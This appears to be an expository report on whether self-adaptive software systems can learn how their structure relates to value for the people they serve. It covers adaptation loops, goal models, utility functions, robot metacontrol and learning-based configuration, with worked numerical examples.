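# Can a self-adapting system learn how its structure relates to its value to people?

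## What does it mean for a system to know how its structure serves people?

A self-adapting system (engineers usually write "self-adaptive") changes its own components, settings or code while in use. It is usually software or a machine controlled by software. A simple example is a news website that adds servers when traffic surges and sends plainer pages if the servers still can't keep up. Engineers' interest in such systems grew quickly in the early 2000s, largely because computer installations were becoming too complicated for administrators to install, tune and repair by hand.

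A self-adapting system exists to serve people. On a news site, for example, the readers want the news, and the owner wants to keep them without overspending on servers. If the site changes itself a hundred times in a month, some of the changes will serve these people and some will not, and the record of that month may hold enough information to tell which did, and perhaps why. Whether the system itself could learn this depends on what exactly it would have to learn, because there are several steps between changing a setting and making someone better off, and the system may have excellent information about one step and none about the next. In this report, a system knows a relation to the extent that it has, and can use, information that correctly predicts or explains that relation, whether or not the system is aware of it.

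### From structure to value

A system's *structure* is its parts, their settings and the connections between them, including its code and its learned weights (the numbers that training sets in a neural network). Its *function* is what the system or any of its parts does in a given environment. An *outcome* is what happens to the users and their world as a result. *Value* is how good that outcome is, as judged by the people the system serves. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, uses "value function" differently, to mean a forecast of future reward.

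With *s* for the structure and *e* for the environment, the relation is a chain:

*s* in *e* → *f*(*s*, *e*) → *o* → *V*(*o*)

A structure *s* in an environment *e* produces behaviour *f*(*s*, *e*). This behaviour leads to an outcome *o*, which people value at *V*(*o*). When chance is involved, an average over the possible outcomes replaces the single *o*.

The environment, *e*, affects more of this chain than the notation suggests. The textbook *An Introduction to Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, 2021) defines the environment as whatever the system's engineer does not control, which can include the users. Because the people are then part of *e*, it affects the outcome as well as the behaviour, and the same behaviour can do good in one household and harm in another. *V* belongs to the people, and nothing in the chain guarantees that the system has access to it.

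An invented example shows how weakly a system's structure, its measured results and its value to people can be linked. A medicine-reminder service runs on a device in a patient's home. When a dose is due, it displays a message, and the patient presses a button to acknowledge it. The service has three optional parts: a spoken reminder, a function that repeats the reminder until the patient acknowledges it, and a call to a nurse. Each part is either on or off, so there are eight possible structures. Suppose that switching on repetition, without changing the other two parts, raises acknowledgements from 70 to 90 per 100 doses but raises doses taken only from 65 to 66, and also annoys the patient.

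The three switches are structure, and what the device does when they are on (speaking, repeating, dialling) is function. A swallowed pill and an irritated patient are both outcomes. The acknowledgement, a button press in the patient's home, is also an outcome of a kind, but nobody wants button presses for their own sake. The service counts them because it can record a press but can't detect whether the patient swallows the pill. A measurable quantity used in place of value in this way is a *proxy*.

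In the example, the proxy rises by 20, from 70 acknowledgements to 90, while doses rise by 1, from 65 to 66. At least 24 of the acknowledgements after the change therefore come without a dose, compared with at least 5 before. These counts don't show whether the patient is better off, because that is a fact about *V*. One extra dose in a hundred may justify a lot of nagging if a missed dose is dangerous, but very little if the pill is a vitamin.

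### The adaptation loop

Engineers still teach a design from IBM for systems that change their own structure. In October 2001, the company released a manifesto warning of a looming crisis of software complexity. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003), written by two IBM researchers, described the company's proposed remedy, which was computing systems that manage themselves, given high-level objectives by their administrators. Such systems would configure, tune and repair themselves, and defend themselves against attack.

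The building block in this design pairs a managed element, such as a disk, a database or a whole application, with an "autonomic manager". The manager monitors the element and its surroundings, analyses the readings, plans a change and executes it. All four activities use a shared store of knowledge. This cycle is the *adaptation loop*, which engineers call MAPE-K (monitor, analyse, plan, execute, knowledge).

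In the reminder service, the loop might monitor the button and find 70 acknowledgements per 100 doses. It compares this with the designer's stored target, say 85, and finds a shortfall. It searches the available structures, picks the one with repetition on, and switches to it. On the next pass the count is 90, above the target, so the loop leaves the structure as it is. Every stage has worked as the designer intended, but the patient takes only one more dose in a hundred and has the nuisance of repeated reminders.

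Weyns defines a self-adaptive system as one that handles changes in its environment, in itself and in its goals with little or no human help, and that is divided internally into two parts. The *managed system* does the work and deals with what he calls domain concerns, the concerns of the users for whom engineers built the system. The *managing system* is a feedback loop that changes the managed system. It has its own adaptation goals and deals with adaptation concerns, which are about how the managed system does its job.

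His running example is a health-assistance system used in research, which resembles the reminder service. The system samples patients' vital signs, and a medical service analyses them. Depending on the result, the system has a pharmacy deliver or adjust medication, or raises an alarm that sends medical staff. Several outside providers offer each service, at different prices and with different failure rates, which drift over time. The feedback loop tracks failures and costs, and chooses providers to keep the average failure rate below a threshold at the lowest possible cost. Weyns also describes a possible second loop above the first, which would look for patterns over time, such as a provider that often fails at certain hours, and bar that provider during those hours.

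Such an upper loop would learn something about how structure produces function but nothing about patients. Its adaptation goals cover failure rate and cost, which are properties of the service, and do not include whether anybody got well. This is a sensible engineering simplification, since a failed alarm is bad for nearly everyone and a designer can rely on that. But it puts learning about structure in the one part of the system whose goals leave out the users' lives, so the loop could improve steadily for years without collecting any observations about value.

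The loop can also act on the controller itself. Sanz, Hernández and Sánchez-Escribano (2012), in *Consciousness, Action Selection, Meaning and Phenomenic Anticipation*, describe a mobile robot in Madrid for which they were building a "meta-control" layer. The lower loop steers the robot through the world. The upper loop observes the state of the robot's control system and reconfigures it when its present structure does not produce the required behaviour. To do this, it needs a *self-model*, an internal description of the system's structure and functions that it can use to predict the system's behaviour. A self-model covers the link from *s* to *f*(*s*, *e*), but the standard for "required" behaviour has to come from somewhere else.

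### The goal-mapping problem

Sanz and colleagues frame this difficulty as a question of whether an artificial agent pursues its own goals or its owner's. They answer that an agent can pursue only goals that are present in its architecture. The owner's goals are outside that architecture, so somebody has to map them onto internal ones, and the mapping may be simple or very tricky. They give the examples of a pump that keeps pumping gasoline through a broken pipe and an oven that keeps heating a chicken that is already cooked.

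The pump still behaves as its designer specified, but *e* has changed. The pipe has broken, so behaviour that used to deliver fuel now spills it. The internal goal was about function (keep pumping), while the owner's was about an outcome (fuel at the far end), and the two coincided until the pipe broke. Bad mappings are hard to catch for this reason, since no amount of testing with sound pipes would have revealed a flaw in this one.

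A better adaptation loop does not cure this by itself, and may make it worse. Give the pump the goal of holding a fixed pressure and the power to adjust its own motor, and it will answer the leak by running faster. Control engineers have one partial remedy, which Sanz and colleagues mention: the cost function, a formula that scores planned courses of action against the task. A cost function with a term for fuel that arrives would stop the pump. Somebody has to think of that term, however, and so the mapping has moved into the formula without going away. (Their own proposal is more ambitious, a machine that acts on predictions of what its owner will experience.)

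Kephart and Chess had raised this worry earlier. They pointed out that self-managing systems would still depend on people for their goals, and would remove many human errors but greatly magnify the consequences of any error in the goals themselves. They added that people would find such an error very hard to trace and correct, because a goal affects the system's configuration only indirectly. They concluded that the goals must be right in the first place, and that systems must behave reasonably even when the goals are wrong. Getting the goals right is hard even when the goal is as plain as "maximize utility", because a person must still specify how much of one good thing is worth how much of another.

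In large installations the mapping also has more than one stage. The slides of IBM's *Autonomic Computing* (2004) show one kind of manager that translates business goals into objectives for the resources beneath it and passes these down, and another kind that translates the goals it receives into operations on a particular resource. At each stage the lower manager receives only the translated goal. If the business wants loyal customers and the first translation is "answer within two seconds", no manager further down can detect that customers are leaving for reasons other than slow answers.

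Fifteen years after Kephart and Chess, the translation was still an open problem. At a 2018 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, a working group on goals discussed how to turn what end-users want, usually expressed in everyday language, into something a machine can process and break down into subgoals. In the seminar's report, *Software Engineering for Intelligent and Autonomous Systems (SEfIAS)*, edited by Gerasimou, Vogel and Diaconescu (2019), the group judged that existing methods need a great deal of human work and lose information that would often have improved the system's performance. The group planned to identify the levels between a person's goal and a goal that a machine can realise, record what is lost at each step, and find a form in which the system could keep it, but it reported no method for doing this.

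The choice of link is part of what disappears. In *Autonomics*, Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019) consider an employer who wants to replace a cleaner with a robot, and ask what kind of specification the robot should get. It might list actions (where and how to sweep), objects (which kinds of dirt to remove, and from where), or results (how the floors and shelves should look at the end). A list of actions fixes function but doesn't guarantee the outcome. A description of results fixes only the part of the outcome that someone thought to describe. Harel and colleagues also ask how the robot will learn the rest, such as that it may have to move small objects or unplug a lamp, and that it might break something. The employer cares about all of this but would have told a human cleaner almost none of it.

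In the model that Weyns teaches, people can change a system's internal goals after the design is finished. An operator can raise or lower the permitted failure rate with a simple update, but adding a new goal, such as a limit on response time, means reworking the managing system too. Harel and colleagues go further and define self-adaptation as the adjustment of the system's goals, as well as its planning, through learning and reasoning. They count it among the five functions of autonomous behaviour, along with perception, reflection, goal management and planning. Such a system could in principle repair a bad mapping or spoil a good one, depending on whether it has learned anything about *V* or only about the quantities that its designer gave it to measure.

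### Three grades of knowing

A system can know more or less about how its structure relates to its value to people, and a claim that it has "learned what works" may mean any of three things.

The least demanding form of this knowledge is the ability to predict the value of structures that the system has already tried. The reminder service could run each of its eight structures for a few months with the same patient, obtain some report of how well each one served, and store the results in a table. If the patient's life stays much the same and the reports are honest, the service needs only this table to choose well. The table need not include what a spoken reminder is or why anybody takes pills. However, it is reliable only for the environment in which the trials took place. If a patient with poor hearing takes over the device, the environment *e* changes and all eight entries may be wrong.

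A system needs to know more to predict the effect of a change it has never made, or has never made in these surroundings. For example, the service may have tried speech alone and repetition alone, and now have to forecast the effect of using both. Adding the separate effects can give an impossible answer. If speech alone also raised acknowledgements by 20, the forecast would be 110 acknowledgements per 100 doses. The two parts presumably work on some of the same forgotten doses, so a usable forecast needs information about how they overlap. With three switches, the service can avoid this problem by trying every structure, but twenty switches give 1,048,576 structures, which is too many to try.

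Kephart and Chess treated a version of this difficulty as central to their programme. They argued that engineers need to understand how the behaviour of many local elements produces the behaviour of the whole, but that this is not enough, because designers start with the global behaviour somebody wants and must find local rules that produce it. They expected this inverse problem to be far from trivial. A self-adapting system that served people knowingly would have to solve a longer one, working back from value through outcome and function to structure, and it would have to do so for structures that nobody has yet run.

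The hardest thing for a system to do is explain which part contributed what, and why. Kephart and Chess also imagine a case of this. An accounting system installs an upgrade of five new modules, and minutes later automatic tests find faulty output in three of them. The system goes back to its old version. A diagnostic component then combines the log files with a map of which modules depend on which, infers which of the three caused the fault, and sends a report to a human developer. This is a full explanation, because it separates the module that caused the fault from those that only passed it on. But it explains only function. The tests define what "faulty" means, and the diagnosis would run the same way if they checked for something no customer cared about.

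The grades therefore apply to each link separately. A system might trace its faults to individual modules and still have only a crude table, or nothing, on what its users get out of it. A service that surveys its patients after every change could predict their satisfaction quite well without a model of how its parts produce it.

The reminder service's rise in acknowledgements from 70 to 90 has two possible explanations. Repetition may reach patients who missed the first message, who then get up, take the pill and press the button, or patients may press the button just to stop the noise. Both explanations fit the number of acknowledgements equally well, so a service that logs only button presses could not choose between them. If the first is right, the service should repeat the message more. If the second is right, it should use a different part instead, perhaps the call to the nurse. A service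 that could count the pills left in the box would have the evidence to choose, because doses should have risen by about 20 per 100 if repetition were reaching patients who had missed the message, and they rose by only 1.

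## How do engineers write goals into self-adaptive systems?

A designer typed in the reminder service's target of 85 acknowledgements per 100 doses, and nothing in the device connects that number to a pill or a patient. Software engineers have developed fuller ways of writing a purpose into a system, and several of these record a whole chain of links from a part of the system up to something a person wants. An engineer nearly always supplies those links before the system runs.

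### Goal models

A *goal model* is a graph that breaks a stakeholder's goal into subgoals and links these to the parts of the system that achieve them. KAOS, i* and Tropos are the best-known methods for building one. These models record why people want the software as well as what it has to do.

Engineers can split a goal into subgoals in two ways. Under an AND-refinement, the system must achieve every subgoal. Under an OR-refinement, achieving any one is enough, so each OR gives the system a choice of structure. Some goals, such as paying for an order, have a clear test, but engineers also use *soft goals*, such as making a shop pleasant to use, which don't. A part of the system contributes to a soft goal positively or negatively, usually only to some degree.

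*Towards Requirements-Driven Autonomic Systems Design* (Lapouchnian, Liaskos and colleagues, 2005) proposed building self-managing software on such graphs. Its example is a meeting scheduler, which collects people's timetables and then chooses a time. A person or the system can do either job, and the system can collect timetables from the participants or from, say, their secretaries, which makes six ways to schedule a meeting. Collecting timetables by hand hurts the soft goal of minimal effort but tends to produce more accurate timetables. The finished system would support all six ways and switch between them at run time, with a separate autonomic manager for each goal in the graph. The position paper sketched this architecture but did not test it.

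A small goal model for the reminder service might look like this:

- Remind the patient of each dose (AND)
  - Announce the dose (OR): display the message, or display and speak it
  - Follow up if the patient does not respond (OR): repeat the message, or call a nurse

| Part | Doses taken | Patient left in peace | Nurses' time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speak the message | helps | hurts | no effect |
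| Repeat the message | helps | hurts | no effect |
| Call a nurse | helps | no effect | hurts |

The service can follow up in either way or both, so six of its eight possible structures achieve the top goal, and the two without any follow-up do not. The graph also shows the designer's reasoning, which a bare target of 85 does not. It shows that repetition is included to get doses taken and that it has a drawback.

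But the word "helps" in the second row is the designer's guess. Repetition brought only one extra dose per 100, so it barely helps, yet a service that reasoned from the graph would keep relying on that link. In goal-oriented methods, an analyst generally sets such links between tasks and goals at design time, according to *Self-Adaptation by Proactive Means-End Reasoning* (Sabatucci and Cossentino, 2016). i* and Tropos call this means-end analysis.

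Lapouchnian and colleagues suggested a safeguard. A goal model can include goals that the users have to achieve. These are the system's expectations of its environment, and the system should monitor them to detect when they stop holding. One such expectation would be that the patient swallows the pill after pressing the button. But the device would need a sensor in the pill box to monitor this, and a designer who had thought to add one would probably not rely on button presses.

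### Utility functions

Helps and hurts can't settle whether the service should repeat the message or call a nurse, because each option helps with doses and hurts something else. For this, engineers use a *utility function*, a rule that gives each state or outcome a number, higher meaning preferred. A common form is a weighted sum over measures of quality:

*U*(*s*) = *w*₁*q*₁(*s*) + *w*₂*q*₂(*s*) + … + *w*ₙ*q*ₙ(*s*)

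Here *q*ᵢ(*s*) is how well structure *s* does on quality *i*, and *w*ᵢ is how much that quality matters.

In *Uncertainty Handling in Goal-Driven Self-Optimization*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2014) attached such a sum to the goal model of an online shop. The shop can show product details as text or with pictures ("multimedia"). When an item in a customer's basket is out of stock, the shop can remove it, order it from a wholesaler or order it from a retailer. These choices give six structures. The four soft goals are fast responses (weight 0.2), usability (0.3), low ordering cost (0.2) and few cancelled orders (0.3). Each part contributes between −1 and 1 to each soft goal it affects. For instance, text contributes 0.7 to fast responses and −0.8 to usability, and multimedia contributes −0.9 and 0.9.

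With the wholesaler handling missing items in both cases, the scores are:

- text: 0.2 × 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.02
- multimedia: −0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.21

Multimedia with the wholesaler has the highest score of the six structures, so the shop adopts it. If a sale brings a rush of visitors, the owner might care more about keeping the pages loading than about how attractive they are. If the weight on speed rises to 0.4 and the weight on usability falls to 0.1, text scores 0.32 and multimedia −0.15. The shop then switches to text, even though every part of it performs as it did before.

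A wrong contribution can reverse it too. Chen and colleagues consider an analyst who underestimates how strongly the display mode affects usability and writes 0.5 and −0.5 instead of 0.9 and −0.8. With the original weights, text then scores 0.11 and multimedia 0.09. Measurement could in principle check the contributions, which are claims about how the shop works, whereas the weights are claims about what people want. Business analysts normally supply both. When one of these numbers is wrong, the only symptom is a poor choice of structure, and the score doesn't show which number caused it.

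Searching through the structures also takes more time and memory as their number grows. On artificially generated goal models, the shop's planner took about three seconds to compare 46,656 structures, and it ran out of memory at 279,936.

### Earned value

A weighted sum ranks the shop's structures but does not show how well the shop is doing. For that, Chen and colleagues use *earned value*, an estimate in dollars of what the shop's completed sales bring to the business. Their formula is:

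earned value = 0.20 × sales − *c* × sales − 0.02 × (1 − usability) × sales

The first term is the shop's margin. The second is the cost of processing the orders, where *c* is 0.05 if the shop removes missing items, 0.065 if it buys them from a wholesaler and 0.075 if it buys them from a retailer. The third accounts for customers who will eventually leave because the site is awkward to use. If sales in a 30-second interval are $200, usability is 0.8 and the shop removes missing items, earned value is 40 − 10 − 0.80 = $29.20. The shop calculates earned value every interval and looks for a better structure when that value falls too far below its recent average.

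This formula comes closer to measuring value than response time does, because the owner cares about dollars earned more directly than about milliseconds. It also combines considerations that simple rules treat one at a time. But Chen and colleagues assume that business experts can write the formula in advance, and their example measures value to the owner. It accounts for customers only through their purchases and a small final term for usability. If sales stayed the same, a drop in usability from 0.8 to zero would lower the earned value from $29.20 to $26.00, or 11%. In practice sales would collapse too, but the difficulty faced by a customer who struggles through and buys anyway has little effect on the earned value.

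### Requirements as objects at run time

Requirements used to be documents that engineers wrote, but a self-adapting system can keep them in memory as objects that it consults and changes while it runs. Researchers call this *requirements reflection*. A related idea is the *awareness requirement*, a requirement about the success or failure of another requirement. For example, the reminder service might have the requirement that the patient acknowledges each message within ten minutes, and an awareness requirement that this must not fail more than twice a week. A third late acknowledgement in the same week would then trigger a change of structure, but a single one would not.

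Engineers can also write requirements that tolerate uncertainty about the environment, using RELAX, a language that Whittle and colleagues introduced in 2009. Chen and colleagues explain that its semantics are based on fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, and that it lets a system temporarily relax its less critical requirements when conditions change. FLAGS, an extension of KAOS by Baresi and colleagues, applies the same idea to goal models by separating crisp goals, which a system either meets or misses, from fuzzy goals, which it can meet to a degree.

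Suppose the online shop has a fuzzy requirement for fast responses, with an expected response time of 1,000 milliseconds. This soft goal scores 1 at or below 1,000 milliseconds and 0 at 1,100 or above, and the score falls linearly in between, so a response time of 1,050 scores 0.5. This makes the shop less likely to rebuild itself over a delay that nobody would notice.

The shop sets the expected time to the average of its last ten measurements, because Chen and colleagues regard a target fixed at design time as uncertain too. The expected time therefore rises when the shop slows down. If response times rose by 0.1% every 30 seconds, they would double in under six hours, and the soft goal would score above 0.9 the whole time. So a requirement that a system can revise for itself needs to be tied to what people will put up with, which past measurements of the system don't show.

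### Functions and their designs in robots

Robotics has a more detailed vocabulary for the lower end of the chain. The meta-control work in Madrid, in which an upper loop reconfigures a robot's controller, led to TOMASys (Teleological and Ontological Metamodel for Autonomous Systems). This metamodel gives engineers a set of terms for writing a model of a particular robot. The examples in the table come from SUAVE, a simulated underwater robot that searches the seabed for a pipeline and then follows it. Rezende Silva, Päßler and colleagues built it as a shared test for methods of self-adaptation (*SUAVE*, 2023).

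| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Function | something the robot must be able to do | generate a search path |
| Function design | one arrangement that performs a function | a spiral path at high altitude |
| Component | hardware or software that a design needs | a thruster |
| Quality attribute | a property for judging designs, which can have required, expected and measured values | water visibility, search performance |
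| Objective | a function that the robot needs at the moment | a search path, while the pipeline is still missing |
| Function grounding | the design now serving an objective | the high spiral, in use now |

A function design links structure to function by recording that a given arrangement of parts performs a given function and how well it should do so. SUAVE has three designs for generating a search path. The high spiral is meant for water visibility of at least 2 metres and has a search performance of 1. The medium spiral is meant for 1 metre and has a performance of 0.5, and the low spiral is meant for half a metre and has a performance of 0.25. A higher spiral is better in clear water because the robot sees more of the seabed at once.

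Suppose the robot is searching with the high spiral and visibility falls to 1.5 metres. The monitor reports the new figure. A rule in the analysis step compares it with the 2 metres that the current design requires, and sets the status of the function grounding to "error". The planning step discards every design that requires more than 1.5 metres, which leaves the medium and low spirals, and picks the one with the higher performance. The execution step switches the path generator to the medium spiral, and the robot descends.

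Rezende Silva and colleagues ran the mission 20 times in each of three conditions, with changing visibility and one thruster failing after 35 seconds. With metacontrol, the robot took 107 seconds on average to find the pipeline and followed 51 metres of it within the time limit. With a fixed structure it took 188 seconds and followed 31 metres, and with structures chosen at random it followed only 4 metres. Adaptation helped in this simulation, but the robot did not have to detect changes in visibility or thruster failures, because the simulator gave it visibility values that varied in a smooth wave and signalled the failures.

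The robot had no part in working out that a high spiral searches well. Its three performance values are each exactly half the visibility that the design expects, which suggests that the engineers were ranking the options more than measuring them. Any other three numbers in the same order would have produced the same choices. The result also doesn't fully measure what a pipeline's owner wants. SUAVE calls it "distance inspected", but the inspection function is a placeholder, so the result is how far the robot followed the pipeline, whether or not it would have detected a crack.

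Other robots that use the scheme also depend on hand-written numbers. *MROS* (Bozhinoski, Garzon Oviedo and colleagues, 2021) describes software tools that bring metacontrol to robots running on ROS, the most widely used robotics framework. In one example, a navigation setup with a laser scanner and a higher speed limit has an expected safety of 0.41 and an energy value of 0.48, while a slower setup with a camera has 0.71 and 0.33. The developer enters these values by hand; the tools can generate launch files and skeleton code, but they can't assess how safe each setup is.

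*MROS* (Rezende Silva, Bozhinoski and colleagues, 2023) sets out what a developer has to provide: the alternative structures, a TOMASys model with the expected qualities of each, programs that measure those qualities, and a file connecting the designs to the commands that start them. A robot crossing a factory floor required 27 function designs. Its missions succeeded 78.5% of the time with adaptation and 65.2% without it, and adaptation also reduced the time it spent outside its safety and energy limits. So a declared relation between structure and quality can be good enough to work from, though here the developers supplied that relation and the robot did not learn it.

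### Planning the task and the structure together

SUAVE's metacontroller picks a structure for the robot's current situation. That structure can be wrong for a later step, and sometimes it is better to change the task. For example, if a delivery robot's lamp fails, it could take a route that avoids dark corridors. *Plan your Self-Adaptation!* (Rezende Silva, John and colleagues, 2026) presents PLANTA, which plans a robot's tasks and its reconfigurations in a single search.

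PLANTA extends TOMASys by linking each action to the functions it needs. Searching for the pipeline, for example, needs a search path and working propulsion. The software translates this model into a standard planning language and adds conditions to every action. Before the robot may search, each function the search needs must be running on the best design currently feasible, and every other function must be off. Switching designs is also an action, so an ordinary planner can put "change to the medium spiral" between two steps of the mission. The software keeps checking the conditions while the robot carries out the plan, and replans if one fails.

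Rezende Silva and colleagues tested PLANTA in two simulated scenarios. In one, taken from earlier work by Cámara and colleagues, a wheeled robot crosses a building in which some corridors are dark or obstructed. PLANTA planned 3.00 times faster at the median than the older method, and its peak memory use was 6.84 times smaller. Its plans were nearly the same, with an identical median path length and about 1% less battery left at the end. Rezende Silva's team could reproduce only the last step of the older method, which probably understates PLANTA's speed advantage, because the missing steps had taken most of the original computing time. But the older method solves a harder problem, because it looks for the best policy given the probabilities of events such as collisions, whereas PLANTA accepts any plan that works and replans if something goes wrong. The comparison of plans covered only journeys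 on which nothing went wrong.

PLANTA did less well in the other scenario, SUAVE. With both thruster failures and changing visibility, the robot followed an average of 43.6 metres of pipeline under PLANTA. It reached between 49 and 50 metres under each of three existing managers, including metacontrol and one based on a behaviour tree (a branching structure that controls which action runs next), and 26 metres with no manager. When thrusters failed but visibility stayed constant, even the robot without a manager did better than PLANTA, at 49.5 metres against 43.6. Rezende Silva and colleagues take these results as evidence that the method can run on a realistic robot, and do not claim that it performs better.

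PLANTA relies on the modeller to specify everything about value. By default, the utility of a design is its declared performance, and the planner treats that number as certain. It picks the best design for each function separately, so it would choose a design that works slightly better for the present step even if it used far more of the battery over the whole mission. It also assigns no penalty to switching between designs. An engineer could add the missing considerations, but only after noticing that they matter, which is the same difficulty as with the broken pipe and the pump.

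### What the systems work out for themselves

In the systems described so far, engineers specify nearly all of how structure relates to value, and the system computes the consequences. There are two partial exceptions.

Sabatucci and Cossentino remove the need to link tasks to goals by hand. In their design, users can give the system new goals while it runs, without saying how to achieve them. Each goal consists of a trigger and a desired final state. The system has a store of capabilities, which are small actions described by the conditions they need and the changes they produce. It uses these descriptions to find a capability, or a combination of them, that leads from the present state to the desired one.

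This is real progress, because the system finds a way to reach a goal that no engineer had paired with that goal. But it finds it by deduction from descriptions of its capabilities, so the result can only be as good as those descriptions. If the reminder service were given the goal that the patient takes each dose when it is due, it would find no way to reach it, because the "display message" capability changes the state of a screen. If a developer had written "dose taken" as the effect of displaying the message, the system would find a way, but in the invented figures it would be wrong for 35 of every 100 doses. A check after each action could expose the error, but only if the device could detect the pill. Sabatucci and Cossentino also leave the influence links of soft goals out of their theory, so a goal is either reached or not, and the theory doesn't account for annoying the patient along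 the way.

The online shop also corrects its own goal model from experience. In Chen and colleagues' design, it records how well each soft goal is met while each part is in use. In their worked example, the response-time goal averages 0.19 over five intervals in multimedia mode, so multimedia fails the goal to a degree of 0.81. Intervals in text mode give a second estimate of 0.75. The shop averages the two to get 0.78, then combines this with the analyst's original figure of 0.9, giving the original a weight of 0.4. The new negative contribution is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.78 = 0.828, which is smaller than the analyst's figure.

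Chen and colleagues compared several versions of the shop over runs of about 30 minutes. With fixed adaptation rules, earned value averaged $29.82 per interval. A version that only learned contributions earned slightly less, at $29.20. It changed structure only once, so it gathered good evidence only about the parts it was already using. The best version, at $31.58, also adjusted the weights and waited for each change to take effect before evaluating it. Without this wait, the shop could swap in a new part, earn less while that part was starting up, and swap straight back. Waiting is a crude way to credit an outcome to the right change, but it roughly halved the number of changes in these runs.

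The shop therefore learned something about how its parts affect measured qualities. This doesn't mean it learned about people, because the experiment had no real customers. The researchers drew usability scores and cancelled orders at random from distributions they had set separately for each structure, so what the shop learned about customers' reactions was what the researchers had put into the simulation.

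A feedback controller, similar to a thermostat, adjusts the weights in response to measured quality, without learning what people want. When the measured quality for a soft goal drops, the controller raises that goal's weight so that the next choice of structure will favour it. If pages load slowly, for example, the weight on speed goes up whether or not any shopper minds the delay.

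## Can a system learn how changing its parts changes what it does?

When the online shop revised its estimate of how badly pictures slow its pages, it learned something about how its structure affects its function. But it had only six structures to choose from, and an analyst had already supplied a rough figure for every part. Most software has far more options, and often nobody can predict what they will do in combination.

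### The size of the problem

A system with *n* on/off options has 2ⁿ possible structures. A reminder service with twenty such options would need about 20,000 years to try every structure for a week each. Trials can also harm users, since a week with a bad structure may be a week of missed doses. A system that learns while in use therefore has to learn from few trials.

It can do so only by assuming that its options combine in a fairly simple way. A common assumption is that their effects add up, with corrections for pairs:

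*f*(*x*) = β₀ + Σ βᵢ*x*ᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ

Here *x*ᵢ is 1 if option *i* is on and 0 if it is off, and β₀ is the result with everything off. The *main effect* βᵢ is what option *i* adds by itself, and the *interaction* βᵢⱼ is the further change when *i* and *j* are both on. Suppose speech and repetition each raise acknowledgements from 70 to 90 per 100 doses when used alone, and together they give 95. Then both main effects are 20, and the interaction is −15, which corrects for the overlap between the two parts: 70 + 20 + 20 − 15 = 95.

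For twenty options, this formula has 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 coefficients, while a formula that allowed for every combination would need as many coefficients as there are structures. If most of the 211 are zero, the model is *sparse*, and a system that can rely on this needs even fewer trials. *A Learning-Based Framework for Engineering Feature-Oriented Self-Adaptive Software Systems* (Esfahani, Elkhodary and Malek, 2013) gives this assumption some support. It reports that only a few interactions usually mattered for any one measure, and that interactions among more than two features rarely mattered.

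### Qualitative relations

An engineer can sometimes supply part of such a model without any trials. Control engineers use the term *system identification* for working out how a system's inputs affect its outputs, usually from measurements. Souza, Lapouchnian and Mylopoulos (2011), in *System Identification for Adaptive Software Systems*, adapted the idea to software that nobody has built yet, when an engineer may know the direction of an effect but not its size. For a meeting scheduler, the engineer might write:

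Δ(success rate of finding a room / number of rooms) > 0

More rooms raise the success rate, but the engineer can add a limit, "enough rooms", beyond which extra rooms make no difference. If two settings each push a measure the same way, the method assumes that changing both pushes it further, unless the engineer has ruled this out. If they push in opposite directions, the method draws no conclusion, because it uses only the direction of each effect and can't tell which is stronger.

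For the scheduler, Souza and colleagues wrote 24 relations between 8 settings and 9 measures. They then simulated a failure to find a room. A program used the relations to propose either reserving more local rooms or looking for a room at a partner institution or a hotel. It also warned against doing both, since extra local rooms are useless if the meeting takes place elsewhere.

The scheduler learned none of this, because a person wrote every relation before the system ran. A sign, like the word "helps" in the reminder service's goal model, also doesn't show the size of an effect. It is the same for a gain of one dose per 100 as for a gain of 20.

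### Learning by trial and error

At the opposite extreme, a system can start without any estimates. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Dynamic Adaptation Planning Method for Architecture-based Self-Managed Software* (Kim and Park, 2009) uses Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that builds a table of scores. The entry *Q*(*z*, *a*) estimates how well things will go if the system adopts structure *a* in situation *z*.

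Their system controlled a robot in Robocode, a battle simulator, and had interchangeable parts for aiming, firing and moving. When something happened to the robot, such as a hit by a bullet, the software noted the situation, including the distance to the enemy and both robots' energy. With probability ε it then picked a structure at random, and otherwise it picked the one with the highest entry for that situation. It swapped the parts and fought on until the next event. Then it calculated a reward *r* and updated the entry:

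new *Q*(*z*, *a*) = (1 − α) *Q*(*z*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max *Q*(*z*′, *a*′)]

The last term is the highest entry for the new situation *z*′. The number α sets how much the latest experience counts, and γ sets how much the future counts. Kim and Park used α = 0.3 and γ = 0.7. With an old entry of 10, a reward of 20 and a best next entry of 10, the new entry is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (20 + 7) = 15.1.

With ε at 0.5, the robot's score rose by about 75 points per ten rounds over 100 rounds against one opponent, from roughly 2,400 to 3,100. When it chose every structure at random, its score fell by 19 points per ten rounds. Kim and Park then froze the learned table and brought in an opponent with different tactics, and the robot could no longer outperform its opponent. Once it could explore again, it gradually pulled ahead, but its score rose by only about 12 points per ten rounds. They report only one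 series of battles per condition, so these trends are rough evidence.

This kind of table has no useful entry for a structure the system has never tried, so it supports only the least demanding grade of knowledge. It also requires a lot of experimenting, which is acceptable in a simulated battle, where losing harms nobody. But a reminder service that picked its structure at random half the time would be experimenting on a patient.

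### FUSION

Esfahani, Elkhodary and Malek's system, FUSION, combined an engineer's knowledge with learning. The engineer supplied a *feature model*, which lists the features the system may switch on or off and the rules for combining them. Their example was a travel-booking website. A small version with seven features had 128 combinations, and rules such as "never use two authentication methods at once" left 48. The version they tested had 78 features. The rules reduced its combinations from about 3 × 10²³ to 2.6 × 10¹³, still far too many to try one by one.

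FUSION therefore fitted a sparse formula to each measure. Before launch, the site ran offline with different features on, and FUSION collected the results. A statistical test discarded features that had no significant effect on a measure, and a learning algorithm fitted the rest. In the small version, the formula for the time taken to return a price quote was:

response time = −0.843 + 1.553*F*₁ − 0.673*F*₂ + 0.709*F*₃ + 0.163*F*₁*F*₃

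The units are standard deviations from the average. *F*₁ keeps evidence of each transaction, and *F*₃ authenticates every request separately. They interact because *F*₁ puts a log between the website and the travel agents, and *F*₃ gives that log extra credentials to pass along. The learning algorithm found the 0.163 but not the reason for it, which the engineers worked out from a diagram of the software.

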